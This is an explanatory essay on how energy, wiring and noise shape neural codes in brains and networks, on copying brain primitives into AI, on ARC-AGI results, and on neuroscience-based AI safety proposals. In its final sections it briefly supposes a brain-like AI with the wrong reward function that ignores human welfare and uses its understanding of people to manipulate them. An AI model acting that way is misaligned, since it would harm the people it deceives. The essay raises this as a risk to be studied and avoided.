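Suppose two uncorrelated quantities each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. Separate cells need a baseline of 1 each, and the squares of these baselines add up to 2. If both quantities can be −1 at once, a cell that adds them needs a baseline of 2, which squares to 4. But if their sum never falls below −1.3, the mixed cell needs a baseline of only 1.3. Its square is 1.69, which is less than 2, so mixing saves energy.

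For any two quantities *s*₁ and *s*₂, measured from their averages, separate cells are best if

(min[*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂])² + 2*w*₁*w*₂⟨*s*₁*s*₂⟩ > (*w*₁ min *s*₁)² + (*w*₂ min *s*₂)²

for every choice of nonzero weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The angle brackets mean an average over the data, and the sign of each quantity is chosen so that its minimum is no further from the average than its maximum. This condition is exact for the linear networks in the theory. In one test, deleting a single data point at the corner of the range switched the best code from separate cells to mixed ones.

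Dorrell and colleagues found the same trend in nonlinear networks. They showed the networks an image with one lit pixel and trained them to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When all combinations of region and position occurred, the networks learned separate units for the two answers. Removing combinations at the corners of the range produced units that encoded both answers. Removing the whole diagonal did not, although it also made the two answers statistically dependent.

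This could explain why the patterns of grid cells only sometimes shift towards rewarded places. According to Whittington and colleagues, recordings from 2019 showed both outcomes, and in those with a shift, the animals kept running the same routes between rewards, so position and reward no longer varied freely. Whittington and colleagues trained models on a similar task. When the objects' positions changed between trial environments, the models developed grid-like units and separate units for position relative to an object. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grids warped towards them.

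The match with the brain is partly built in, because the researchers required the model to perform path integration, which they knew would help to produce grids. They did not specify separate cells for position and objects, which appeared only when activity had to be non-negative. But the theory came after the recordings, so a new experiment that changes only the range of an animal's experience would be a stronger test.

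Limiting energy use can also change which algorithm a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a task with four data points, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A third input also gives the answer, through a difference of size Δ. A trained network uses two hidden units to read the third input when Δ is large, but four units, one for each data point, when Δ is small. Devon Jarvis and colleagues, who devised the task, attributed this switch to how quickly the network learns each solution, but Whittington and Dorrell show that minimizing energy use predicts the same switch. A network needs large weights to amplify a small difference, and large weights use more energy.

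### Saving energy by predicting

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain subtracts what it expects from incoming signals, leaving mostly the errors. Engineers usually build this subtraction into a model's wiring. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) tested whether penalizing a network's energy use could produce the subtraction instead.

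They used a recurrent network with 784 units, each of which received one pixel of a handwritten digit. The digits came in numerical order, starting again at 0 after 9, but the handwriting varied. At each step, the network calculated

*p*(*t*) = *W* *h*(*t* − 1), *a*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) + *x*(*t*), *h*(*t*) = max(0, *a*(*t*))

where *x* is the image, *p* is the input that units receive from one another, *a* is their total input and *h* is their activity. Training adjusted *W* to minimise the average size of *a*. The network couldn't learn to ignore the images, because the connections from the pixels were fixed.

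All ten networks learned to inhibit the pixels of the next digit, and the inhibition became more precise as the sequence went on. Each network developed about 17 units that carried predictions, mostly at the edges of the image, where the pixels are nearly always black. About 550 other units responded differently when a wrong digit interrupted the sequence. When Ali and colleagues silenced the prediction units, the network stopped improving after its first rough prediction. Silencing the same number of other units had little effect.

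However, the cost is lowest when *p* equals −*x*, so minimising it is nearly the same as training the network to predict its input, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. The more interesting result is that the networks developed separate prediction and error units without being built that way. This division was weaker with colour photographs, where the networks had 3,072 units but averaged only about two prediction units.

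The definition of energy also matters. Other networks minimised only their activity, using strong inhibition across the whole image and no sharp predictions. This reduced firing but increased the energy used for signalling between units so much that total energy use rose. Ali and colleagues assumed that signalling between units accounts for two thirds of the energy and firing for one third, though they report that the comparison holds for other proportions.

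In a more controlled comparison, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025, *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*) trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and another ten on the same task with an added penalty for energy use. The penalised networks used fewer spikes in every layer and had smaller weights, but misclassified 2.41% of the digits, compared with 1.83% for the others. The penalised networks could also partly recreate their internal response to an expected digit from feedback alone, and they responded differently to expected and unexpected digits, roughly as neurons do in recordings.

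Each simulated neuron in this study had two parts, one for signals from the layer below and one for feedback from the layer above. The energy penalty was the difference in voltage between the two parts. It favored feedback that matched the input, so here too the researchers partly built prediction into the penalty. They ran the later tests on one network from each group, which makes it harder to know how reliable the differences are.

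A third study produced a representation less directly related to the training penalty. In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) gave a recurrent network small crops of photographs, as if an eye were jumping between seven points. The network received the direction and length of each jump but never the eye's position on the whole picture, and they penalised it only for the total input to its units. A linear probe could still read the eye's position from the network's activity, explaining 91% of the variation in horizontal position and 93% in vertical position.

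The network also used this position code. Nortmann and colleagues silenced the 22 of its 4,096 units that contributed most to the probe. Without them, the network inhibited the current crop instead of the next one, and the correlation between its inhibition and a perfect prediction fell from 0.46 to 0.05. Networks trained to recognise objects, or to give crops from the same scene similar representations, didn't develop the position code.

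The network had to path integrate to track its position. Unlike the disputed grid cell models, it wasn't trained to reproduce simulated place cells. But its position units were tuned to broad regions, such as the left or the top of the picture, and Nortmann and colleagues don't report a lattice. Here the energy penalty affected what the network encoded, since the networks trained for other goals had no position information.

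### Wiring length and layout

Rearranging units is a simpler change than rotation. If two units swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes the same thing and each unit keeps its tuning. The swap changes the amount of wiring in a brain but makes no difference in an ordinary artificial network.

Suppose four cells sit in a row, 1 mm apart, in the order A, B, C, D. If A connects to C and B connects to D, the connections take 4 mm of wiring. In the order A, C, B, D, they take 2 mm. A penalty on wiring length therefore favours one layout over another, even when the content and the axes stay the same.

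Penalizing long connections during training can also affect which connections a network learns. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg and colleagues gave the units of recurrent networks positions in a three-dimensional box, penalized long connections more than short ones, and trained the networks on a simple navigation task. Compared with networks whose penalty ignored distance, these formed tighter clusters with fewer long links, as brains do, and units with related functions tended to be close together. Many units still responded to mixtures of quantities. The penalty also depended on how easily signals could travel between two units by other routes, so distance wasn't the only difference between the two sets of networks.

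Topographic vision models place the units of an image network on a simulated sheet of cortex. In 2024, Eshed Margalit and colleagues trained such a model to learn from pictures and to make neighbouring units respond alike. The preferred angles of units in an early layer formed pinwheels, and a later layer developed patches of units that responded to categories such as faces. In 2025, Neil Rathi and colleagues applied a similar method to a language model and found clusters of units that responded more to nouns or to verbs.

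These models use similarity between neighbours as a substitute for wiring length, which builds in smooth maps. The match with the brain is more informative when the researchers did not specify the pattern, as with the pinwheels, or when one rule produces realistic layouts in both early and late visual areas.

### Noise and spikes

There is less evidence about the effects of noise and spikes. All of Zhang and colleagues' networks used spikes, so their experiment tests only the effect of energy use. Ali and colleagues' networks learned to predict without spikes, which suggests that predictive coding doesn't depend on them. Whittington and Dorrell guess that spikes, dendrites and ion channels usually have little influence on a brain's algorithms, though they mention that some neurons compute with the exact timing of spikes.

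Noise can affect a code by favouring small weights. Suppose a unit receives input from two others, one through a weight of 10 and the other through a weight of −10. If both senders have an activity of exactly 1, their signals cancel. But if each sender's activity varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the receiver's input varies with a standard deviation of 1.4. With weights of 1 and −1, that standard deviation is only 0.14. Ali and colleagues show mathematically that their energy penalty favours small weights for this reason when the inputs are noisy. On a noiseless chip, large weights would not add this variation.

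Among the grid cell studies, Banino and colleagues came closest to testing noise when they trained their network with dropout, and their disputed grid-like units depended on it. But dropout silences whole units, whereas in the brain individual synapses fail.

### Many features in few units

The networks described so far had at least as many units as quantities to represent. An ordinary network may have far more features to represent than units. It can then represent them as overlapping directions, which AI researchers call superposition. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2022 with very small networks. In one example, a network represented five features with two units by giving them directions 72 degrees apart around a circle.

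The overlap causes interference. If one feature is active at strength 1, reading along its two nearest neighbours gives cos 72°, or 0.31, and along the other two gives −0.81. A network can ignore all four by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. But if two features 144° apart are active together, each reading falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the same rule sets both to zero. The reading for the feature between them is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so it looks active although it isn't. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active together.

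This is one reason researchers who study language models often look for directions in the activity instead of single units, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. It also limits what the energy theory can explain, because Whittington and colleagues' result assumes that the network has enough units to represent each quantity separately and reads them all out exactly.

Brain cells certainly respond to mixtures of quantities. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 units recorded in 43 regions of the cortex during a complex task, and found that the cells rarely fell into distinct functional groups. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each cell usually represents one quantity, at least if the measured quantities are the ones the brain uses.

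Mixing differs from superposition, however, because a brain could mix ten quantities across ten cells, or across a thousand, without giving any two of them overlapping directions. The codes in Posani and colleagues' study had many dimensions, which doesn't suggest that the cortex was short of dimensions in that task. The contrast is even clearer in fruit flies, where cells in the mushroom body, a region involved in learning, combine their inputs almost at random. Whittington and colleagues note that this increases the number of dimensions about tenfold.

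Extra dimensions can make a later decision easier. Suppose an animal gets food if exactly one of two lights is on. No weighted sum of a cell for light A and a cell for light B is high only in those cases. With a third cell, C, that fires only when both lights are on, the sum A + B − 2C is 1 when exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise. A brain may therefore use energy on mixed cells to make its readout simpler. Superposition serves a different purpose, fitting many features into a small space.

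Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that tight limits on energy and wiring favour sparse signals in brains, while plentiful computing power allows dense codes in artificial networks. They don't test this theory by training networks under different limits. To demonstrate superposition in the brain, researchers would need to show that a group of cells carries more features than it has dimensions, which is difficult because nobody has a full list of the features.

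### The same content in different places

People's brains allow a natural comparison of layouts because everyone's cortex has the same kind of cells, but functions within a region can be in different places. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, a 2026 study by Bogdan Petre, Martin Lindquist and Tor Wager, compared fMRI data from 414 people. In higher regions of the cortex, representations were similar across people even though the layouts differed considerably.

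Petre, Lindquist and Wager describe the method in an earlier conference paper, *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies* (2025). They divided the brain into 518 regions and compared 207 pairs of unrelated people under 23 conditions, including gambling, memory and movement tasks. They compared layouts by checking whether the same spots in a region were active in both people. They compared content using representational similarity, so two people's content could match even if their active spots didn't.

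Other studies support this separation. In an example from *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity*, a pair of twins seemed to process a film more like each other than like an unrelated person, but the unrelated person had the same responses at different places in the cortex. *Hyperalignment* describes a method that uses responses to a film to translate between people's cortical layouts. In several visual regions, the method could use other people's data to predict where a person's cortex responds to faces, with local correlations above 0.80 between the predicted and measured maps.

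Petre and colleagues found that in brain regions with strong architectural constraints, differences in layout went together with differences in representation. These regions include sensory and motor areas with a lot of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. The researchers see a parallel in artificial networks, which can learn similar representations from different random starting weights if their architecture leaves enough freedom. The study only observed people, so it can't show that myelin or wiring caused the difference between regions.

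The origin of the shared content is also less clear. The 2025 analysis estimated heritability at 4% for layout (range 2% to 6%) and 1% for representation (range −2% to 5%). The ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that layout is more heritable. That analysis found no effect of a shared early environment, whereas the 2026 study of 394 twins reports that representations are sensitive to the environment in which people develop.

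These scans also can't show whether people share the same axes, because fMRI can't distinguish individual neurons. A region could represent the same content in two people even if its individual neurons respond to different mixtures of that content in each person.

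## Copying the brain's primitives into AI

Engineers can build the brain's primitives into networks by hand, as the designers of VOneNet did with a model of the visual cortex, rather than wait for networks to develop them on their own. It is less clear how much of the brain's detail they need to copy. In the 2019 exchange, Byrnes thought that engineers might roughly copy the brain's algorithms but not its synapses. He later defended this view in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, a LessWrong post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

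### Simple jobs with tangled mechanisms

Byrnes accepts that much of the brain may be impossible to understand in practice. One of his examples is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about thirty neurons that sets the rhythm of the stomach muscles. Neuroscientists have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but still can't fully explain how it works. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals. Byrnes took this account from a history of neuroscience and said he hadn't checked its references.

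His other example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. A program varied the circuit at random, tested each version on a real chip, and kept the versions that best distinguished a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. The final circuit used only 37 logic gates, which seems too few for the job. It also behaved differently on other chips of nominally the same kind. Some of its transistors weren't working as on/off switches, and parts of the circuit seemed to affect one another through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. Byrnes expects neurons to work similarly, because each has many physical side effects that evolution could use.

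Both circuits do something simple, however. A program can produce a rhythm with one line:

*x*(*t*) = sin(2π*t* / *T*)

where *T* is the length of a cycle. Thompson's task is hardly more difficult. A program can count how many times the signal rises in a hundredth of a second, which is 10 times for the lower tone and 100 times for the higher one. Neither program works like the original circuit, and both run on any ordinary computer.

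Byrnes claims more generally that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, and then write ordinary code that does the same. He reasons that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so the useful part of a circuit's behaviour should be explainable in terms of those regularities.

The two examples favour Byrnes's claim because each circuit's job was known from the start. Thompson chose his circuit's task, and a rhythm is easy to see in a recording. For many brain circuits, most of the work is finding out what they do. Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, because he thinks it has one general job, which is to learn to predict what will happen and choose actions that bring reward. Any trick it uses should improve its predictions, its search or its choices, so researchers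 know where to look.

He is much less confident about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, regions below the cortex that he thinks contain evolved instincts. An instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499 could survive because it helped on balance, but there would be no tidy description of what it computes. For the same reason, he thinks a complete account of a worm with 100 neurons would be harder to produce than an account of human intelligence. "Human intelligence" refers to a known set of abilities, whereas any quirk of the worm's neurons could be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations.

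Spikes may be another detail that engineers can ignore. When a commenter argued that efficient human-level AI would eventually need spiking chips, Byrnes replied that the algorithms behind human intelligence may be badly suited to spiking neurons, and that evolution used them because it had nothing else to build with. A fast serial processor can imitate a slower parallel one, but not the reverse. So there might be large shortcuts that use a fast serial step, and nobody would find them by studying brains, which never had that option. Byrnes put the chance that the first chip designed for a human-level algorithm will use spikes at under 10%, and said the number wasn't based on much.

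### Does intelligence depend on living cells?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Philosophers usually ask whether some other material could in principle run the brain's computations. Chirimuuta thinks this is the wrong question, since a copy is no use if it needs a data centre the size of Asia. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that meets two conditions:

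1. People could feasibly run it in a fundamentally different material, given the resources they can realistically expect to have.
2. It is detailed enough to account for everything that researchers know the system can do.

A laptop meets both conditions. Today's artificial networks, as descriptions of the brain, meet the first but not the second, because they leave out chemical signalling. A simulation of every molecule might meet the second, but it would take far too much computing to meet the first.

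Her argument that the brain can't meet both conditions is about energy. As an analogy, a person signalling with one arm conveys one bit if the arm can only be up or down, but log₂ 16 = 4 bits if the viewer can distinguish 16 angles. The second code conveys more because it uses what arms in particular can do, which also makes it harder to transfer to something else, such as a lamp that is only on or off.

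Brains are made of living cells and evolved with limited energy, so Chirimuuta expects evolution to have used as many of the cells' physical properties as it could. A design that works in any material has to ignore most of those properties, and may even use energy to suppress them, as a computer does when it runs a fan to keep heat from disturbing its calculations.

Thompson's circuit illustrates her argument. It needed only 37 gates because it used physical effects that a chip designer would suppress, which is also why it didn't transfer reliably to another chip. But it also illustrates Byrnes's argument, because a few lines of code can do the same job on a bigger machine.

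Much of the disagreement is therefore about the second condition. Chirimuuta wants a copy to account for all the brain's known cognitive abilities, and her idea of human-like AGI includes consciousness and understanding. Byrnes wants only the useful part. Chirimuuta accepts that artificial networks may have an "alien" form of intelligence, so they could become very capable without refuting her.

Chirimuuta also leaves open how much energy it would take to imitate the brain. If the brain uses its material efficiently, imitating it in another material will take a lot of energy, but it could still be feasible. Chirimuuta says researchers could still estimate how much computing the chemical signals would take. Byrnes estimates that a computer could be about 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. If the brain uses 12 watts,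 such a computer would use 120 kilowatts, which would cost $12 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It is also unclear how much of the chemistry matters. Chirimuuta herself cites a very simplified model of the cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

### Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic hardware, which imitates neurons physically, is a compromise between ordinary chips and living cells. Chirimuuta notes that most designs use conventional silicon and copy the brain's electrical signals but not its chemistry.

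Large neuromorphic systems are still far less efficient than the brain. Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses up to 2,600 watts. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at 12 watts it uses roughly 1/16,000 as much power per neuron. Intel says Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times faster than real ones, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 800, but its neurons are also much simpler.

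IBM's NorthPole chip, from 2023, copies the brain by placing memory right next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, but it doesn't use spikes. IBM reported that the chip classified about 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a graphics processor made with similar manufacturing technology. Brains and chips both use more energy moving information than computing with it, so keeping memory close to computation may be more useful to copy than spikes.

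Neuromorphic chips have not replaced ordinary ones. The leading AI models of 2026 run on graphics processors and similar digital chips, which work well with existing software and training methods. Byrnes had the impression that most neuromorphic researchers work on low-power sensors, where saving energy matters more.

Others are trying materials closer to cells, such as membranes with artificial ion channels. Organic devices can use little power, but they tend to be slow, variable and unstable. Chirimuuta writes that neuromorphic engineers have not yet explored living neural tissue, though researchers in a neighbouring field have. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs reported that neurons grown on a grid of electrodes got better at the video game Pong, and in 2025 the company launched a computer containing living neurons. Playing Pong requires far less than the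 robust, adaptable intelligence that Chirimuuta thinks living cells make possible, so these devices don't yet test her claim.

### Core knowledge and the ARC tests

Engineers can also copy the brain's concepts and ignore its circuits altogether. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge provides a list of candidates. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), Spelke and Katherine Kinzler described four systems that emerge early in childhood and support later learning, and considered a fifth for social life. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) gives short definitions of the four:

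- **Objects.** The world consists of things that hold together, continue to exist and don't pass through one another.
- **Agents.** Some things act in order to reach goals.
- **Number.** Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Space.** Things have distances and simple shapes.

Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long infants look at something, since they look longer at what is new or unexpected. In 2000 Fei Xu and Spelke reported that six-month-olds noticed a change from 8 dots to 16 but not from 8 to 12. This fits Weber's law, which also describes the number judgements of monkeys and crows. But infants can learn a good deal in six months, so such results can't establish that the systems are innate.

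The AI researcher François Chollet made core knowledge the basis of a test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wanted to compare how efficiently people and machines learn, which is only fair if both start with similar knowledge. Each puzzle in the test, now known as ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line has to bounce off a red obstacle. The puzzles involve objects, geometry and quantities up to about ten. Thinking about agents can also help, because some pairs look like the start and end of a purposeful action, but Chollet says it may not be strictly necessary.

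The most direct way to give a machine this knowledge is to write it as a small programming language. Its primitives might be "find the objects", "keep the largest" and "turn it red". A search program then tries combinations of them until one produces the right output for every example. The winning program in the first ARC contest, in 2020, worked roughly like this and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles.

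The difficulty is choosing the primitives. A language with 100 of them allows a million programs of three steps and ten billion of five. Fewer primitives shorten the search but leave more puzzles that no program can solve. A general language such as Python can express any solution, but its programs are longer and therefore harder to find. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) notes that the languages able to solve all the existing puzzles are massive and might still fail on new ones.

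Even "object" is hard to define in advance. Two touching squares may be one object in one puzzle and two in another, and *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) notes that recognising an object in these puzzles can depend on context. So there is no obvious limit to the ways of applying the short list of core concepts.

### How AI systems came to solve ARC-AGI-2

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, show how quickly AI systems improved without such a list. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle in it. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% in May 2025. The later scores come from *ARC Prize 2025*, the contest report by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026); Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026); the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026); and OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra*.

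| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% | Not given |
| NVARC, the contest winner | November 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement program | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Land's solver | February 2026 | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | By March 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | Not given |

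The scores are not strictly comparable because the contest tested entries on a fully private set of puzzles and limited their computing power, while OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of effort.

NVARC used test-time training. A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, but NVARC's network trained further on the examples in each new puzzle, which specialized it for that puzzle. The team also relied heavily on artificial puzzles in training.

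Many other systems use what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. A program proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, and uses the errors to propose a better one. Jeremy Berman's version writes its solutions in plain English. Another version writes them in Python and builds a library of reusable functions, so it creates some of its own primitives.

Land had language models propose answers separately through text, images and code. A judge model then read all the reasoning together before choosing, which often let it pick a correct minority answer over a popular wrong one. Land also found that detailed instructions on how to reason made the proposals less varied and the results worse.

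The commercial models refine their answers within their written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think both solved one puzzle from the original test, but Pro used 96 tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how GPT-6 Astra solves ARC-AGI-2.

Going by these descriptions, none of the leading systems depends on a hand-written language of core concepts. The hand-written part was mostly a procedure for proposing, checking and revising. But the systems had plenty of opportunity to learn the concepts. The public training puzzles are meant to teach all of them, and language models also learn from huge amounts of human writing about objects, numbers and shapes.

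Some of the improvement may also come from familiarity with the test. Chollet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain digits without mentioning ARC or colours, yet its reasoning used ARC's colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. They concluded that its training data included a lot of ARC material, but they couldn't tell how much this helped.

Much smaller networks allow a better test of what a system needs to know in advance. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. It looks for the shortest description of that one puzzle, and it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the original test and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. But its designer built in some knowledge of geometry by making the network treat rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike. This built-in knowledge probably matters more than it would in a large language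 model, because CompressARC has so little data to learn from.

ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games, is harder to prepare for. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had written, and 99.9% when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With its reasoning preserved, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

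In its notes, the model invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, how long a mechanism was, and which steps to take in which order. So a trained network can produce something like a small language of objects, numbers and positions when a task requires one. But the notes don't show that its internal code for an object resembles an infant's. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that the model is AGI.

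### Learning about objects from video

Infants learn about objects from a moving world rather than from grids, so video models are a closer comparison. In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model named PLATO on simple animations in which the objects were already picked out. For each frame, PLATO received the outline of every object and a label that followed the object from frame to frame. It stored a separate code for each object and learned to predict how the codes would change.

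The team tested it much as psychologists test infants, by comparing its surprise at possible and impossible events:

surprise = ‖predicted code − actual code‖

PLATO passed tests of five principles about how objects behave, including that objects continue to exist when hidden and that solid objects don't pass through each other. For example, its measured surprise should be larger if a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out than if the ball reappears. As little as 28 hours of training video was enough for PLATO to pass. Similar models without separate codes for objects did much worse.

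Three years later, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta showed that a model called V-JEPA could learn some of this without being given objects as input. V-JEPA is trained on ordinary videos with parts hidden, and it predicts a learned summary of each hidden part rather than its exact pixels. On IntPhys, a test that pairs possible with impossible clips, its prediction error was higher for the impossible clip 98% of the time. Models that predicted pixels scored close to chance (50%). A version of V-JEPA trained on only about a week of video did better than chance.

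But V-JEPA scored only 66% and 62% on two other tests. In 2025 Meta also released IntPhys 2, a test with more complex scenes. Most models scored close to chance on it, while people were nearly perfect.

Built-in objects are therefore not necessary for a basic grasp of physics, though they may reduce the data a model needs. The two studies don't show how much, because they used different videos and tests. PLATO also had an advantage over infants, because it never had to work out where one object ends and the next begins. The prediction target made a large difference too. V-JEPA had no list of concepts, but its designers chose to have it ignore unpredictable details, which seems to have helped it represent objects.

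### Copying human social instincts

Some proposals for making AI safe also depend on copying the brain, though its motives more than its concepts. Byrnes makes one in a series of posts that he revised and summarised in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He thinks someone may eventually build an AI that learns the way the brain does. In his account, the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply a reward function, a rule that scores what happens as good or bad. Pain is bad, for example, and eating when hungry is good. He thinks compassion and a sense of justice also come, directly or indirectly, from these innate rewards.

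The programmers of a brain-like AI would have to write its reward function themselves. Byrnes argues that the wrong one would produce an AI that doesn't care whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows what to write. He therefore wants researchers to work out which circuits produce human social instincts and what those circuits compute.

The primitive that AI must copy from the brain is the reward signal that makes people care about others' welfare. Without it, an AI could understand exactly what people feel and use that knowledge only to predict or manipulate them. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and video games from rewards. If its reward were always zero, he says, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. He also cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, social contact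 and aggression, and expects to find the same in people.

An AI would need more than a copy of the brain's reward signal. If the cortex learns its own concepts, genes can't specify which one means "a friend in pain", so the reward circuits need some way to detect when that concept is active. An AI that copied the reward signal without this link might learn to value the wrong thing, such as smiling faces instead of people's welfare. Even with the correct link, its concept of goodness might match ours only in ordinary situations, which could happen if moral concepts are merely convergent.

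This proposal seems to conflict with Byrnes's exception, because the hypothalamus and brainstem are where he least expects to find describable functions. He answers that researchers only need to understand the circuits behind a specific set of social behaviours, not every instinct, and he thinks those circuits compute fairly simple functions. But he also expects them to be harder to understand than the neocortex, and he doesn't think they are necessary for AGI. If he is right on both points, engineers could build AI with human abilities before anyone knows how to make it kind in the way humans are.

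The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is also disputed. Many evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, and some cognitive scientists, such as Joshua Tenenbaum, think it contains innate structure. If people are born with a system for recognising agents, their social instincts may rely on it, and an AI with a copied reward function would need a substitute for that system. V-JEPA's results partly support Byrnes, since they show that a network can learn at least one core concept from experience. But the results concern objects, and recognising a mind may be harder.

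Byrnes's proposal also concerns brain-like AI, which doesn't exist yet. Today's language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and he thinks the methods that make them fairly obedient won't work for a brain-like AI.

### Training AI on brain recordings

A second approach could start with existing models. Developers already train language models on people's choices, such as which of two answers they prefer. But a model can learn to make the same choices for different reasons, and then go wrong in an unfamiliar situation. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, consider whether brain recordings could help, because they contain information about how a person reached a decision. In its simplest form, training would minimise

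error on the ordinary task + λ × error in predicting the brain recordings

where λ sets how much the brain data count. What must transfer here is the human representation of a situation, including states that people can't easily report, such as an intention or a judgement of trust.

Related methods that use richer behavioural data have had some success. In one method, people say which of several pictures are most alike, and a vision network learns to organise its categories to match. These networks learn new categories from fewer examples and perform better on unusual pictures. In another, people click on the parts of a picture that matter for recognising it. Networks trained to attend to those parts rely less on fragile fine detail and are more robust to adversarial attacks.

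There is less evidence that training on actual brain data helps. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a study by Omer Moussa and colleagues, who trained speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The models became better at tasks that depend on meaning and relied less on low-level features of sound. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) combined data from several people and reports up to 50% better predictions of brain activity. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because the models were trained to predict brain activity.

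Researchers also need to know whether a benefit comes from the brain signal itself or whether any extra training would produce it. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) addresses this by comparing three versions of a language model. One is trained to match brain recordings better, one is trained to match them worse, and one keeps its original match. For the second version, a small added network learns to predict the recordings, while the language model is trained to make this prediction harder. A separate part of the training preserves the language model's ability to predict text.

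As of November 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that brain data had made a model safer. One team tried to improve language models with fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, perhaps because it had too little data.

The small amount of data that brain recordings provide is a serious obstacle. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, while one of the best methods for reading text from fMRI recovers about 7. At those rates, ten hours of speech contain about 175 kilobytes of information, and ten hours in the scanner yield about 31. Electrodes inside the brain have reached 13 bits a second, but they require surgery. Brain recordings are therefore worth collecting mainly when they contain something that people can't or won't say.

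Predicting the recordings accurately wouldn't establish that a model had learned the features people use. Networks can predict brain activity well and still classify pictures by texture where people use shape. Similarly, a model could match the brain's response to ordinary moral questions by using a feature that usually accompanies the morally relevant one. In a new situation where only one of the two was present, the model would rely on the wrong one. The recordings may also miss part of what makes people respond as they do if Chirimuuta is right about the importance of chemical signals, because fMRI measures blood oxygen.

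A perfect copy of the brain would bring its own problems, since people wage wars, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, one of them admits that many of the most relevant abilities are poorly understood. Neuroscientists don't yet know how people balance competing rewards or simulate other minds well enough to cooperate.
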